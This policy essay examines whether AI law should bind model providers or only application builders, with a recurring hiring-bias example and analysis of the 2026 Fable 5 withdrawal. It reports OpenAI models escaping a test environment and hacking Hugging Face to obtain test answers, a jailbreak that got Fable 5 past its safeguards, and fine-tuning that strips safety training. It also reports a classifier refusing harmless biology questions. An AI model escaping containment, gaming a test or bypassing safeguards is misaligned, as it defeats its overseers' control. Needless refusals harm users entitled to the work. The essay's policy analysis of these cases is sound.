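The warning about disclaimers concerned the same draft exemption that OpenAI wanted to rewrite. Gebru and colleagues agreed with OpenAI that its wording could discourage providers from looking for risks. OpenAI wanted better conditions for the exemption, while Gebru and colleagues wanted developers to check a model before release whether or not they knew how customers would use it.

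Sarah Myers West, one of the brief's authors, told Hendrix (2023), in *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*, that the discussions behind it started before ChatGPT came out. The brief's breadth reflects that timing.

### What the advocates ask for now

In the United States, investors have become prominent advocates of regulating only applications. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) argues for this approach on behalf of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He points out that lawmakers left the internet's basic protocols alone and regulated the browsers and websites built on them. He adds that if someone hurts another person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and has no separate rules for making hammers.

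But a16z now accepts some duties on model providers. The firm's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* suggests that developers of the more powerful base models disclose each model's developer, release date, the period its training data covers, and its intended uses, languages and terms. The firm also wants Congress to lead in regulating model development and the states to police harmful uses.

a16z's position on lawsuits is closer to the original argument. Its *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* recommends that courts presume users are liable for what a model produces in response to their prompts. An injured person could overcome the presumption by showing that the developer was clearly responsible, for example because it intentionally designed the product to do wrong.

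OpenAI has moved further. It publishes summaries of its training data to meet its duties as a model provider under the AI Act, according to its guidance for customers. In June 2026 it issued a blueprint for US governance of the most capable AI systems. Khan (2026) analyses the blueprint provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that in March 2025 Mensch still thought the AI Act had been premature and too focused on technology, but called the rules "workable" and named other problems as more serious for Europe.

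The White House leans more towards regulating uses. Besides the liability shield, it recommended in March 2026 that Congress create no new federal rulemaking body for AI and leave applications in each sector to existing regulators. R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* welcomes this approach and expects a federal law to override mainly state rules on large frontier companies and their models.

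Someone who says "regulate uses" may therefore mean that model providers should have no duties, or only that most duties should fall on others. The objections below are to the first claim, and a supporter of light disclosure rules could accept several of them.

### Harms that need no application

Premise 1 is true for the rejected job applicant, because A's model did her no harm until B put it in a ranking tool and C relied on the ranking. But other people suffer harm before any product exists.

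Training data is the clearest case. Gebru and colleagues note that models have memorised and reproduced phone numbers, addresses and medical documents. Mehtab Khan, another author of the brief, gave Hendrix the example of a model that imitates musicians who haven't been paid. A regulator would want to know where A got the music and on what licence terms. Those questions concern A's own conduct and would arise even if A had no customers.

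Supporters can reply that privacy and copyright law already bind the company that supplies the model, so it doesn't need extra duties under an AI statute. This is a good reply, although a musician will struggle to enforce her rights if she can't find out what the training data contained. Supporters who make this reply also concede that some harms don't depend on how the model is eventually used.

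Somebody usually does have to use a model before its dangerous capabilities cause harm, but that user may be a criminal who has no intention of following rules for applications. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) cites researchers who showed that a drug-discovery model could also be used to find chemical weapons. In testimony on openparliament.ca, a witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee argued that some of the more extreme risks "irreducibly, come from the model". He said that regulating the uses of a general-purpose model one by one would fail because nobody can list them all.

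Perault would punish the criminal who misuses a model, just as the law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer. But Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* points out that a model's design can make some harm less likely, whereas nothing in a hammer's design can stop its owner from hitting someone. Mistral's first model answered requests that competitors had trained their models to refuse, which supports this point. Such safeguards are far from perfect, and Perrigo noted that researchers had found ways to prompt ChatGPT to bypass its filters. Still, a law that binds only legitimate builders and deployers of applications gives no one a duty to make the criminal's task harder.

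Boine and Rolnick also mention a chatbot that falsely accused a radio host of embezzlement and lawyers who relied on invented court cases. These examples are weaker evidence against premise 1, because both harms came through an application and a broader application law could cover them. They do count against regulating only a short list of high-risk uses.

A model can do damage even while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company's investigators reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but could not identify the model. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible (Weil, *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*). OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. The models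 escaped a test environment meant to isolate them, then broke into Hugging Face's servers to get the answers to the test.

The intruders reached a limited set of internal data and some service credentials. No application builder or outside customer was involved. Weil, a law professor, observes that most existing and proposed AI rules apply only once a company releases something. Hugging Face could try to sue, but it would have to prove that OpenAI had been careless, which Weil thinks might be quite difficult.

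A supporter of application-only regulation could call the test a use. OpenAI chose the test and knew the most about it, so premises 1 to 3 would then support regulating OpenAI. Lawmakers could write a rule on uses that covered internal testing, but that rule would bind a model provider during model development, which application-only regulation is supposed to avoid.

### One flaw in many products

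Premise 2 is hard to deny. B and C choose how to use the model, and they usually know more about that use than A does. But A can sometimes see it too. OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that supplying GPT-3 by API let it review sign-ups, oversee use and stop repeated abuse. A month later the US government warned that suppliers might see very little. Both can be right, because what a supplier can see depends on how the model reaches the customer.

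Knowing how a model will be used is also different from knowing how the model behaves. In Gao and colleagues' hiring audit, the bias varied from model to model. If A's model is biased, every hiring tool built on it may start with that bias. The Future of Life Institute describes a foundation model as a "single failure point" for this reason.

A single builder can easily miss a small bias. Suppose B's tool recommends 50 percent of one group for interview and 47 percent of an equally qualified group. By the usual statistical standards, B would need results for roughly 4,400 applicants from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap. A small builder may never have that many. But if tools based on A's model screened a million people from the disadvantaged group, the same gap would mean 30,000 fewer of them were recommended.

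B could get round the shortage of applicants by testing the model on made-up candidates, as Gao and colleagues did. So B could detect the flaw, but it would be wasteful for hundreds of builders to run the same test on the same model.

Supporters can fairly reply that many faults appear only in context, like the racial and gender gaps that grew once researchers made the hiring task more realistic. If A's model passed its tests, that would not show that B's finished tool was fair, so B has to test its own product whatever A does. This is a strong reason to regulate B, but a much weaker reason to excuse A from testing the model that all the products share.

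### Duties the builder can't carry out

Premise 3 assumes, often wrongly, that whoever chooses how a model is used can also prevent or reduce the harm. A builder with only API access can at most fine-tune a model, according to Tech Policy Press' *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, and paying for each request discourages extensive routine testing. OpenAI is phasing out even fine-tuning for its models.

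Boine and Rolnick trace the problem to the idea of intended purpose. Under EU product law, a synthetic fabric for reinforcing roads must meet a different standard from one for dams. The manufacturer can comply because it knows the purpose before it makes the fabric. The Commission's proposal treated AI the same way, with rules on design, data and accuracy that depended on the intended use and the people affected.

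A foundation model reverses the order, since the provider trains it first and customers find uses later. Boine and Rolnick argue that the provider can't choose suitable data and accuracy targets for every possible use. They argue that the organisation that later adopts the model is in no better position, because it would need access to the training data and technical documentation and, in most cases, the ability to fine-tune the model. Many of these organisations are schools, courts and emergency services. Boine and Rolnick expect some to ignore the rules, others to avoid the technology, and few to have the resources to comply.

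Their criticism counts against a law that puts every duty on the deployer, but it also supports the industry's complaint that a model provider can't sensibly follow rules written for a particular use. Model providers need duties that don't depend on the use. For example, Boine and Rolnick suggest that providers should publicly disclose the "hand patches" they add to block particular harmful requests, so that outsiders can see which underlying problems remain.

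a16z has a more sophisticated defence of premise 3. Economists often recommend placing liability on the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. Critics say this is the model provider, because users can't change a model's parameters. a16z agrees that the companies behind a system are better placed to change its design, but warns that they would do so too broadly. To stop a few people from extracting illegal content with repeated manipulative prompts, a company might block whole subjects or give everyone vaguer answers.

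This argument is persuasive when the user wants to do harm. The AI researcher Andrew Ng gives an example in *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews*. A model asked for a product review can't easily tell an honest customer from a spammer, so it makes sense for the Federal Trade Commission to pursue the spammer and leave the model's maker alone.

The hiring tool is different because nobody misused it, and neither B nor C wanted a biased ranking. If someone hits a neighbour with a hammer, the attacker is to blame, but if the head flies off in normal use, people reasonably ask how the manufacturer made it. Perault's examples concern criminals and other people who break the law with a tool, so they have little bearing on a product that fails someone who is using it properly. A provider also would not have to refuse whole subjects to reduce a model's preference for certain names,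 although the correction might have other drawbacks.

A company that uses a flawed model to screen job candidates can reduce some harms without repairing the model, for instance by withholding candidates' stated gender and race from it. Gebru and colleagues, who oppose regulating only applications, therefore overstated their case when they claimed that only changes to the model itself could address risks such as bias.

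Mensch expects regulated builders to force providers to improve. This could work where a builder can detect a flaw and switch to a better model. It will work less well where the builder can't see the flaw, switching is expensive, or rival models share the problem. Few companies sell the leading models, so many builders have little bargaining power. Economists have modelled how firms respond when the law regulates only one layer, and their results don't always support leaving providers unregulated.

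### Who bears the cost

Perault's main concern in premise 4 is for new model makers. A large company can put dozens of lawyers and engineers on compliance, he writes, and a startup can't. The researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), similarly argues that if the makers of general-purpose tools are liable for every misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will be able to make them. a16z adds that developers would be less willing to release open weights, because they can't control what other people do with them. B would also suffer if it had fewer models to choose from.

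But if the law leaves A out, either B and C have to pay to find and fix the flaws, or the flaws remain and the applicant loses the job. Many application developers are small firms. The Future of Life Institute notes that the European Digital SME Alliance, on behalf of 45,000 enterprises, objected to putting a disproportionate burden on these developers. Startups could therefore lose out whether or not the law covers A.

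Some invented numbers show how to compare the two costs. Suppose 500 builders make hiring tools with A's model, and each spends €20,000 on testing, including €5,000 to check for flaws in the model itself. The model checks cost €2.5 million in total. If A could do the check once for €300,000 and share results that builders trusted, the total cost would fall by €2.2 million. The builders would still spend €7.5 million testing their own products. With only ten builders, the duplicated checks would cost €50,000, so requiring A's €300,000 test would waste money unless it also found something the builders couldn't.

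The case for duties on a provider gets stronger as more products depend on its model. It also depends on what those duties would cost, but neither Perault nor the Future of Life Institute gives figures. An article in Verfassungsblog (2023) estimated the cost of basic safety work and concluded that even smaller European providers such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha could afford it.

Lawmakers can limit the burden on new entrants by imposing heavier duties on larger providers. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, defended such tiers as a fair compromise in 2023, according to Best of AI's summary. Italy, France and Germany opposed the tiers. Yet a16z now accepts the basic idea, since it would exempt less powerful models from the disclosure rules it proposes. The objection that regulation crushes startups is strongest against uniform, expensive duties, and much weaker against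 a short disclosure form or rules for the largest companies.

Another argument is that AI development is too hard to define. A speaker on an a16z podcast, transcribed by StationLM, argued that definitions of AI soon look silly and leave loopholes, whereas a law can describe a harmful use. For the most advanced systems, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes avoiding this problem by regulating large AI developers as companies, much as American law regulates insurers and financial firms. Lawmakers would not need a definition that sorts every model correctly, but they would still have to decide which companies to cover. Carnegie presents this as one part of AI regulation and doesn't suggest replacing rules for narrower systems.

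a16z calls regulating development a "bank shot", meaning an indirect way to make AI safer. That is probably right for fraud, since prosecutors can go after the fraudster. But rules for application builders don't address a model that escapes from its developer's test environment. Voluntary codes might help, but a provider can leave one just when following it becomes expensive. The Future of Life Institute notes that the European Commission couldn't stop X, formerly Twitter, from leaving the EU's code on disinformation.

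### How much of the argument survives

Premise 2 needs little change, but the others need limits. Harm depends on how a model is used when it reaches people through a product, but not when it comes from data collection or an internal test. Whoever chooses the use should have the duties that require knowing about that use, as long as they can perform them. The concern about cost is a good reason to avoid imposing heavy duties on every model provider regardless of size.

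These narrower premises support dividing duties among the companies. B should test its ranking tool, and C should check that the ranking suits the job. A should not have to pass a hiring audit, a medical-device assessment and a lending review before selling access to a model that customers might use in any of these fields.

The premises don't justify exempting A from duties for its own work, such as documenting training data, testing for dangerous capabilities, securing test environments and telling customers about flaws it has found. A can do all of this without predicting what B will build. Flaws like the slight bias in hiring are harder cases because they begin in A's model but matter only in B's product. How much the law should require of A in these cases depends on which flaws A can find and fix more easily than B.

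## What the model provider and the application builder each know and control

A company needs knowledge to find a flaw and control to fix it, but companies in an AI stack often have only one of the two. Knowledge means the facts about a risk that a company has or could reasonably obtain. Control means the power to change the outcome by altering the model or the product, or by stopping its supply. Both are grounds for responsibility, but they support different duties. A company that knows of a danger it can't remove can still warn somebody who can. If a company could remove a danger but doesn't know about it, the legal question is whether the company should have looked for it.

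GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, lets programmers choose among models from several companies. On July 30, 2026, one of those models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, produced more errors than usual. GitHub's *Copilot model Claude Fable 5 experiencing elevated errors* (2026) attributed the errors to an upstream model provider. GitHub knew that part of its product was failing and could tell its customers, but it needed the provider to fix the cause. Company B would be in a similar position if it found that certain names lowered an applicant's score. With only API access, B can't retrain the model. It can withhold the names, report the fault to A or buy another model, but the fault stays in A's model until A fixes it.

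A, by contrast, can retrain the model but has never seen B's rankings or C's applicants. Even a provider that runs a product itself can't learn everything from its own tests. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine. The first attempt lost money. Months later, with better models and a second AI acting as chief executive, the business did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, however, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

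Claude was acting as an agent, meaning it carried out a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gaps between what the model provider, the system builder and the deployer each know. This seems plausible, since an agent's behaviour depends on the tools it can use and the people it deals with, and the model provider may see neither.

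### Who can take which precaution

Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* uses the example of software that summarises doctors' notes. The model provider decides on training, general testing, safeguards and documentation, while the software company handles clinical validation, fine-tuning, human review and error monitoring. The software company can't easily identify weaknesses inherited from the model, and the provider can't foresee every clinical use.

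This division depends on how the builder gets the model. The table shows who can take each precaution, not who does or who should pay for it.

| Precaution | API access | Open weights | After the builder fine-tunes the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and documenting training data | Provider | Provider, before release | Provider for the original data, builder for the data it adds |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Provider; the builder can test only by sending requests | Provider before release; afterwards anyone with the weights and enough skill | Builder for the finished model; the provider can test in advance what fine-tuning might bring out |
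| Refusals and filters | Provider; the builder can add its own filters | Provider trains the refusals, but others can remove them | Builder can weaken them; the provider can still filter requests if it hosts the model |
| Monitoring of use | Provider for traffic it can see, builder for its own product | Builder or deployer, whichever runs the model | The provider too, if it hosts the model |
| Validation for the particular field | Builder and deployer | Builder and deployer | Builder and deployer, who have to repeat it |
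| Human review of results | Deployer, using a product that the builder designed for review | The same | The same |
| Response to an incident | Provider repairs the model, builder repairs or changes the product | Builder; the provider can warn people and publish a corrected version | Builder repairs its own changes, provider repairs the original model |
| Withdrawal | Provider for the model, builder for the product | Builder for its own product; nobody can recall every copy | Provider if it hosts the model, otherwise only the builder |

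In every column, the builder and the deployer remain responsible for validation and human review. A can't check whether B's ranking picks out good nurses because A doesn't know what the hospital needs, and B can't change the data A's model was trained on.

Most of the differences between API access and open weights concern what happens after the provider supplies the model. With API access, the provider can keep filtering, monitoring and repairing the model for as long as it supplies it. With open weights, the provider has to do nearly all of this work before release. This affects how a legislature should write the duties. A duty to test before release works for both kinds of provider, but a duty to monitor customers would be pointless for one that has published its weights.

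### How a provider can act on a product after the sale

The provider's mildest means of control is an acceptable use policy, which lists what customers may not do with the model. Honest customers can learn the limits from it, and the provider gains an agreed reason to refuse service to customers who break them. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) report in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that many providers also forbid attempts to bypass a model's safety features and say they monitor customers for violations.

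Monitoring is easiest when the model runs on the provider's own servers, because every request passes through them. But a request doesn't always show its purpose. "Score this résumé out of ten" could come from an application builder's hiring tool or from an applicant who wants to improve her own résumé. Thousands of such requests from one account, all with the same job description, would be much better evidence of a hiring tool. The provider can see that pattern only if it keeps records of past requests.

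Some providers also use classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Classifiers suit dangers that show up in a single exchange, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. But a biased ranking looks like any other, and A could detect the bias only by comparing many rankings.

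A provider can also update the model. One update can fix a fault in every product that uses the model by API, which no builder could do, but it can also introduce a new fault into all of them. The people who use those products may not hear about the update. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) notes that providers can change how an AI system behaves without notifying its deployers.

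Finally, a provider can cut off one customer's access, as Anthropic did with Windsurf, or withdraw the model from everyone. The possibility alone gives A some influence over B, which A could use to insist on bias testing. But A can also use it for commercial ends, such as weakening a competitor. A law that relied on providers to police their customers would have to account for both motives.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

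On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a few trusted partners working on cyber defence.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and disabled both models for every customer. It told customers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its other models would keep running.

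The order covered only foreign nationals. Anthropic had complete control over access to the models but no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so American customers lost access too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls for determining users' nationality.

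The episode began when researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon sells access to Claude models and knew about the flaw, but only Anthropic could repair the safeguards. Anthropic thought the finding was minor. In its tests, less capable models, including some from competitors, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also argued that if the government applied this standard to the whole industry, it would essentially halt new releases by all the leading providers.

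For products built on Fable 5, the effect was immediate. GitHub (2026) added the model to Copilot on June 9 and had to remove it on June 12. Copilot's users could still use the product by switching to other Claude models, including Opus 4.8. A company whose product relied on Fable 5 alone would have had to shut it down or move it to another model at once. If B had been that company and had switched models, it might have ranked applicants for weeks with a replacement whose biases it had never tested. A promise of six months' notice in B's contract would not have helped much, since a provider can't delay complying with a government order to honour a contract.

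The government lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after the withdrawal (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day. Customers who bought access through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer, though *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that they regained it soon after. So how long a product went without Fable 5 depended partly on where its builder had bought access.

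The returned model also behaved differently. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but acknowledged that the classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained of worse performance, including refusals to answer basic biology questions. A builder that had tested its product in the three days before the withdrawal would have needed to test it again in July.

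The withdrawal shows that a provider can stop supplying a hosted model within hours. For a fault like the one in the hiring example, though, A would usually do better to repair the model or, if it knows which customers use it for hiring, to warn them. Switching off the model would stop the children's stories and the contract drafts along with the biased rankings.

### Privacy terms, cloud resale and open weights

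Many business customers want the provider to keep none of their data. The other Claude models in Copilot ran under "zero data retention", so Anthropic did not store users' prompts or the models' answers. For Fable 5, Anthropic insisted on keeping prompts and answers for up to 30 days so that it could look for harmful use. It promised not to train its models on them and to delete them afterwards. GitHub left Fable 5 off by default for business customers, whose administrators had to accept the retention before anyone could use the model.

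Anthropic acknowledged that this policy "carries real costs for us with customers", and by September it had made an exception. When GitHub added the successor model, Fable 5.1, it announced that retention was still the default but that certain enterprise customers could have zero retention (GitHub, 2026). How much a provider can see therefore depends partly on the terms of sale, which it may relax for customers it wants to keep.

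There are good reasons to limit what providers keep. If A stored B's requests for 30 days, it would hold the résumés of people who had never dealt with A and might object to its having them. Williams and colleagues warn that duties to monitor could encourage widespread surveillance, particularly if providers had to store conversations for long periods. A legislature that wants A to detect misuse has to decide how much of other people's data A may keep to do so. To detect slight biases, it might prefer to have A test the model on made-up candidates, which requires no real applicants' data.

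When a cloud company resells access to a model, it sits between the model provider and the application builder, and it may be better placed than the provider to notice misuse. A monitoring duty that applied only to the company that trained the model would not cover the reseller. The law could instead place the duty on whichever company runs the model and handles the requests.

A provider that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its later control over the model. Fast Company Middle East notes that a few weeks after the US order, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model and then published the full weights. If a government told Moonshot to withdraw K3, the company could take down its download page, but existing copies would still run. Moonshot could also publish a corrected version, but users would not have to install it.

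A provider that publishes its model's weights chooses to give up control of the model. Before that, it can test the model or delay publication. It makes sense to judge the provider by what it could have done before publication, without expecting it to monitor how strangers use the model afterwards.

### Builders who modify the model

Williams and colleagues study builders that change a foundation model, either by fine-tuning it or by adding software around it that extends what it can do. Their article doesn't cover builders that use the model as it comes. There are many builders of the kind they study. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from more than 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year.

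Modifying a model can weaken the provider's safeguards. Williams and colleagues cite research from 2023 and 2024 showing that fine-tuning can cheaply undo a model's safety training while leaving most of its abilities intact. One group did this to GPT-4 through OpenAI's own service, and the company's safeguards didn't catch it. Another found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Those models are old and providers have been working on the problem, so the results don't show how easily today's safeguards fail. Accidental weakening matters most for a well-meaning company like B, which might fine-tune A's model on past job applications and not think to check whether it still refuses dangerous requests.

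A modification can also make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues cite an analysis of techniques for improving a model after its original training. Most of the techniques improved test results more than using five times as much training computation would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. A provider that tests only the model it releases may therefore underestimate what its customers will be able to do with it.

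There is much less evidence of actual harm. Williams and colleagues found verifiable examples "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused a particular harm. Their clearest case is image generators, since modified versions have made more realistic deepfakes possible, but they could not establish whether the deepfakes in the news came from modified models.

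They compare three options for lawmakers, who could also combine them:

- **Regulate the builders directly.** The regulator could then act against a builder that makes a model more dangerous, and careful builders would know what the law expects. But the law would cover thousands more companies, many of them small, and some would lack the access they need to find or reduce the risk.
- **Make the provider deal with modification risks.** It could screen customers, restrict some kinds of fine-tuning, monitor use, and leave a safety margin when it tests a model. Many providers already do some of this. However, the regulator might be unable to act against a builder that got round the restrictions, and a cautious provider might ban modifications that people would benefit from. Many of these measures would also be impractical for open weights.
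- **Add no new duties.** Lawmakers could clarify how ordinary liability law applies, or publish voluntary guidance. This is cheap and leaves room to learn. But small builders may ignore guidance, and injured people may struggle to prove that anyone was careless.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance for both providers and builders. They say that any law already requiring providers to reduce the risks of their models should also require them to consider how customers might modify those models. They would regulate builders directly only if evidence of harm accumulates, and even then only some builders.

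Their proposed test begins by asking whether the original model is itself subject to regulation. If it is, a builder would have duties if it had knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards. It would also have duties if it had some other reason to believe that its changes might create an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the provider or a large gain in the model's abilities in a dangerous field. Such a builder would have to register with the authorities. It would also have to show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had taken effective measures against it. (The EU's AI Act has its own threshold for treating a company that modifies a model as a provider.)

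This test would cover a company that deliberately removes safeguards. It would probably not cover B, whose hiring tool raises a different kind of risk, so B's duties would have to come from employment law or rules on automated decisions. The test is also weaker against accidents, because a builder that never checks its fine-tuned model won't know if it has damaged the safeguards. If A tells its customers which kinds of fine-tuning tend to weaken its safeguards, though, a builder that goes ahead without testing has reason to believe it may have created a risk.

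### Errors that several products share

A provider may be the only company able to see that problems in different products have the same cause. Suppose its model makes mistakes with unfamiliar names. A hiring tool built on it might lose applicants, a hospital's software might mix up patients, and a bank's might reject genuine customers. Each builder would see only a few odd cases. If all three reported them to the provider, it could recognise the pattern and repair the model for everyone.

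*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) lists correlated bias and correlated failures among the factors that can make harm from a foundation model severe. "Correlated" means that products fail together or in the same way, which also makes it harder for people to find an alternative. For example, a job applicant rejected by one biased tool can apply elsewhere, but may face the same bias if other employers use tools built on the same model.

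Switching to another supplier doesn't always help. One incident that Allmendinger and colleagues analyse is a 2020 study of speech recognition from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. All five systems made more mistakes with Black speakers, and on average they got about 35 percent of words wrong for Black speakers and 19 percent for White speakers. In Gao and colleagues' hiring audit, by contrast, the bias differed between models. A builder therefore has to test the alternative to know whether switching would help. The speech study also shows that outsiders can find a shared flaw without a provider's help if they can use the systems and know what to test for.

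### What outsiders can find out

An application builder's knowledge of a provider's model depends heavily on what the provider chooses to publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 providers out of 100 on how much they disclosed about their leading models. It used a list of indicators and information collected from or about each company.

The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, and the bottom three (Mistral, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 15. The overall average had been 58 in 2024, but the researchers changed many of the indicators and added new companies, so the fall isn't entirely due to greater secrecy.

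Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computation used in training, how people use their models after release, and what effects that use has. So in hiring, an outsider usually can't find out how many tools rely on A's model or how many people those tools assess. Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models scored slightly higher than others, mostly because they disclosed more about downstream matters such as their usage policies.

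The index measures what providers disclose, so a provider with a low score may still know a great deal. IBM's score suggests that much of the secrecy is a choice, although IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which gives it more reason to answer their questions. Open weights don't guarantee disclosure. Among companies with open models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30. A builder that downloads a model from one of those three can change it freely and still know little about how the company made it.

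When something goes wrong, outsiders also have trouble working out who was involved. Allmendinger and colleagues gathered 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026. For each incident they recorded three roles, using definitions based on the AI Act. The deployer (C in the hiring example) used the system, the provider (B) supplied it under its own name, and the upstream provider (A) supplied the component that failed or through which the harm occurred. Two Claude models marked each role as "named", "described" (for instance, "a US regional bank") or "unknown". They worked from the incident records and news articles, and could not fill gaps from general knowledge.

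Articles about an incident don't always identify the provider. In 2018, a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 Amazon workers went to hospital. The coders identified Amazon as the deployer but marked the provider as unknown because the articles didn't name the robot's maker.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether companies had warned investors about such risks, so their main analysis covers the 1,901 incidents they could compare with a company's filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Those incidents can't show how often each role can be identified, because an incident qualified only if the coders had already linked it to a provider or deployer that files with the commission. The full set is a better guide, and in it the coders found no named provider or deployer for 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents involving malicious use, or 45 percent.

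The two coders also had more difficulty with deployers than with providers. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored between 0.86 and 0.92 for providers and between 0.66 and 0.84 for deployers.

Adding upstream providers to the analysis brought in only 53 more incidents. But the analysis left out private companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that supply many of the leading models, and the coders could identify an upstream provider only if the records or articles named it. If a newspaper reported on C's biased hiring tool without mentioning A, A would not appear in the data. The small increase therefore doesn't show that foundation models seldom contribute to harm.

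In the filings, companies had already warned investors about the relevant type of risk in 58 percent of the incidents where they had supplied the system, but in only 24 percent of those where they had merely deployed it. Deployers may know less about the risks, or, as Allmendinger and colleagues suggest, they may rely on general warnings about defective products.

### A rule based on information and ability

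In a voluntary guidance profile from the University of California, Berkeley, Barrett and colleagues propose that a company should take on a risk-management task if it has enough information or capability to do something constructive, or could develop that capability. It should also take on the task if it has substantially more information or capability than the other companies in the supply chain.

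The rule works well when one party has the knowledge and another has the control. B can't repair A's model, but it can help by reporting any bias it finds. A can't judge whether B's tool picks good nurses, so that task falls to B and C. A also gains nothing under the rule by staying ignorant, because it could easily develop the ability to test its model for bias. In this respect the rule is stricter than Colorado's actual-knowledge test.

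But "could develop" needs a limit, since almost any company could develop almost any capability if it spent enough. A two-person startup could in theory build a laboratory for testing dangerous capabilities, but it would be absurd to require one. Besides cost, lawmakers should consider whether anyone wants a company to have a piece of information before requiring the company to collect it. Before June 2026, Anthropic could perhaps have developed a way to check every user's nationality, which would have let it comply with the US order without cutting off Americans, but many people would rather not show a passport to use a chatbot.

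If the rule were based only on what a provider can do today, a provider could shed most of its duties by publishing its model's weights. Basing it on what the provider could do at the time of release avoids this. That also fits the other advice in Barrett and colleagues' profile, which is to release models in stages and decide at each major step whether to go ahead.

The rule is hardest to apply when several companies qualify. Both A and B could test for the bias against certain names. A can test once for everybody and can also repair the model, so the comparative half of the rule favors giving the task to A. But B also has enough ability to do something constructive, so the rule assigns the task to B as well. This overlap helps with prevention, since B may catch what A misses. However, if neither runs the test and an applicant loses a job, the rule doesn't determine how much each should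 pay.

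## Who is responsible when several companies contribute to one harm

If neither A nor B tests for the bias and an applicant loses an interview because of it, A can say that B should have tested its own product, B can say that the bias came from A's model, and C can say that it bought the tool in good faith. All three statements may be true, but if a court accepted them all as excuses, the applicant would get nothing.

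Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described it in government, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Thompson preferred to ask whether each official had helped cause the outcome and had acted freely and knowingly. He thought the usual approaches, blaming whoever was in charge or blaming the organisation as a whole, distorted the idea of responsibility.

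His later example is the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which killed 11 workers and released nearly 5 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. BP was in charge of the well, Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton had cemented the well. A presidential commission found identifiable mistakes by all three. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, points out that the answer to who is responsible depends on how narrowly one asks the question. Perhaps no individual caused the environmental damage as a whole, but investigators can find out who skipped a usual safety precaution. In the hiring example, they could probably find out who decided to release the model without testing it on different names, even though the broader question of who made hiring unfair has no good answer.

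Thompson also argues that an executive can be responsible for a particular crew's mistake without having foreseen it, because some mistakes are so common that any competent manager should guard against them. By the same reasoning, if A knew that customers commonly use its model to screen applicants, it can't excuse itself just by showing it had never heard of B.

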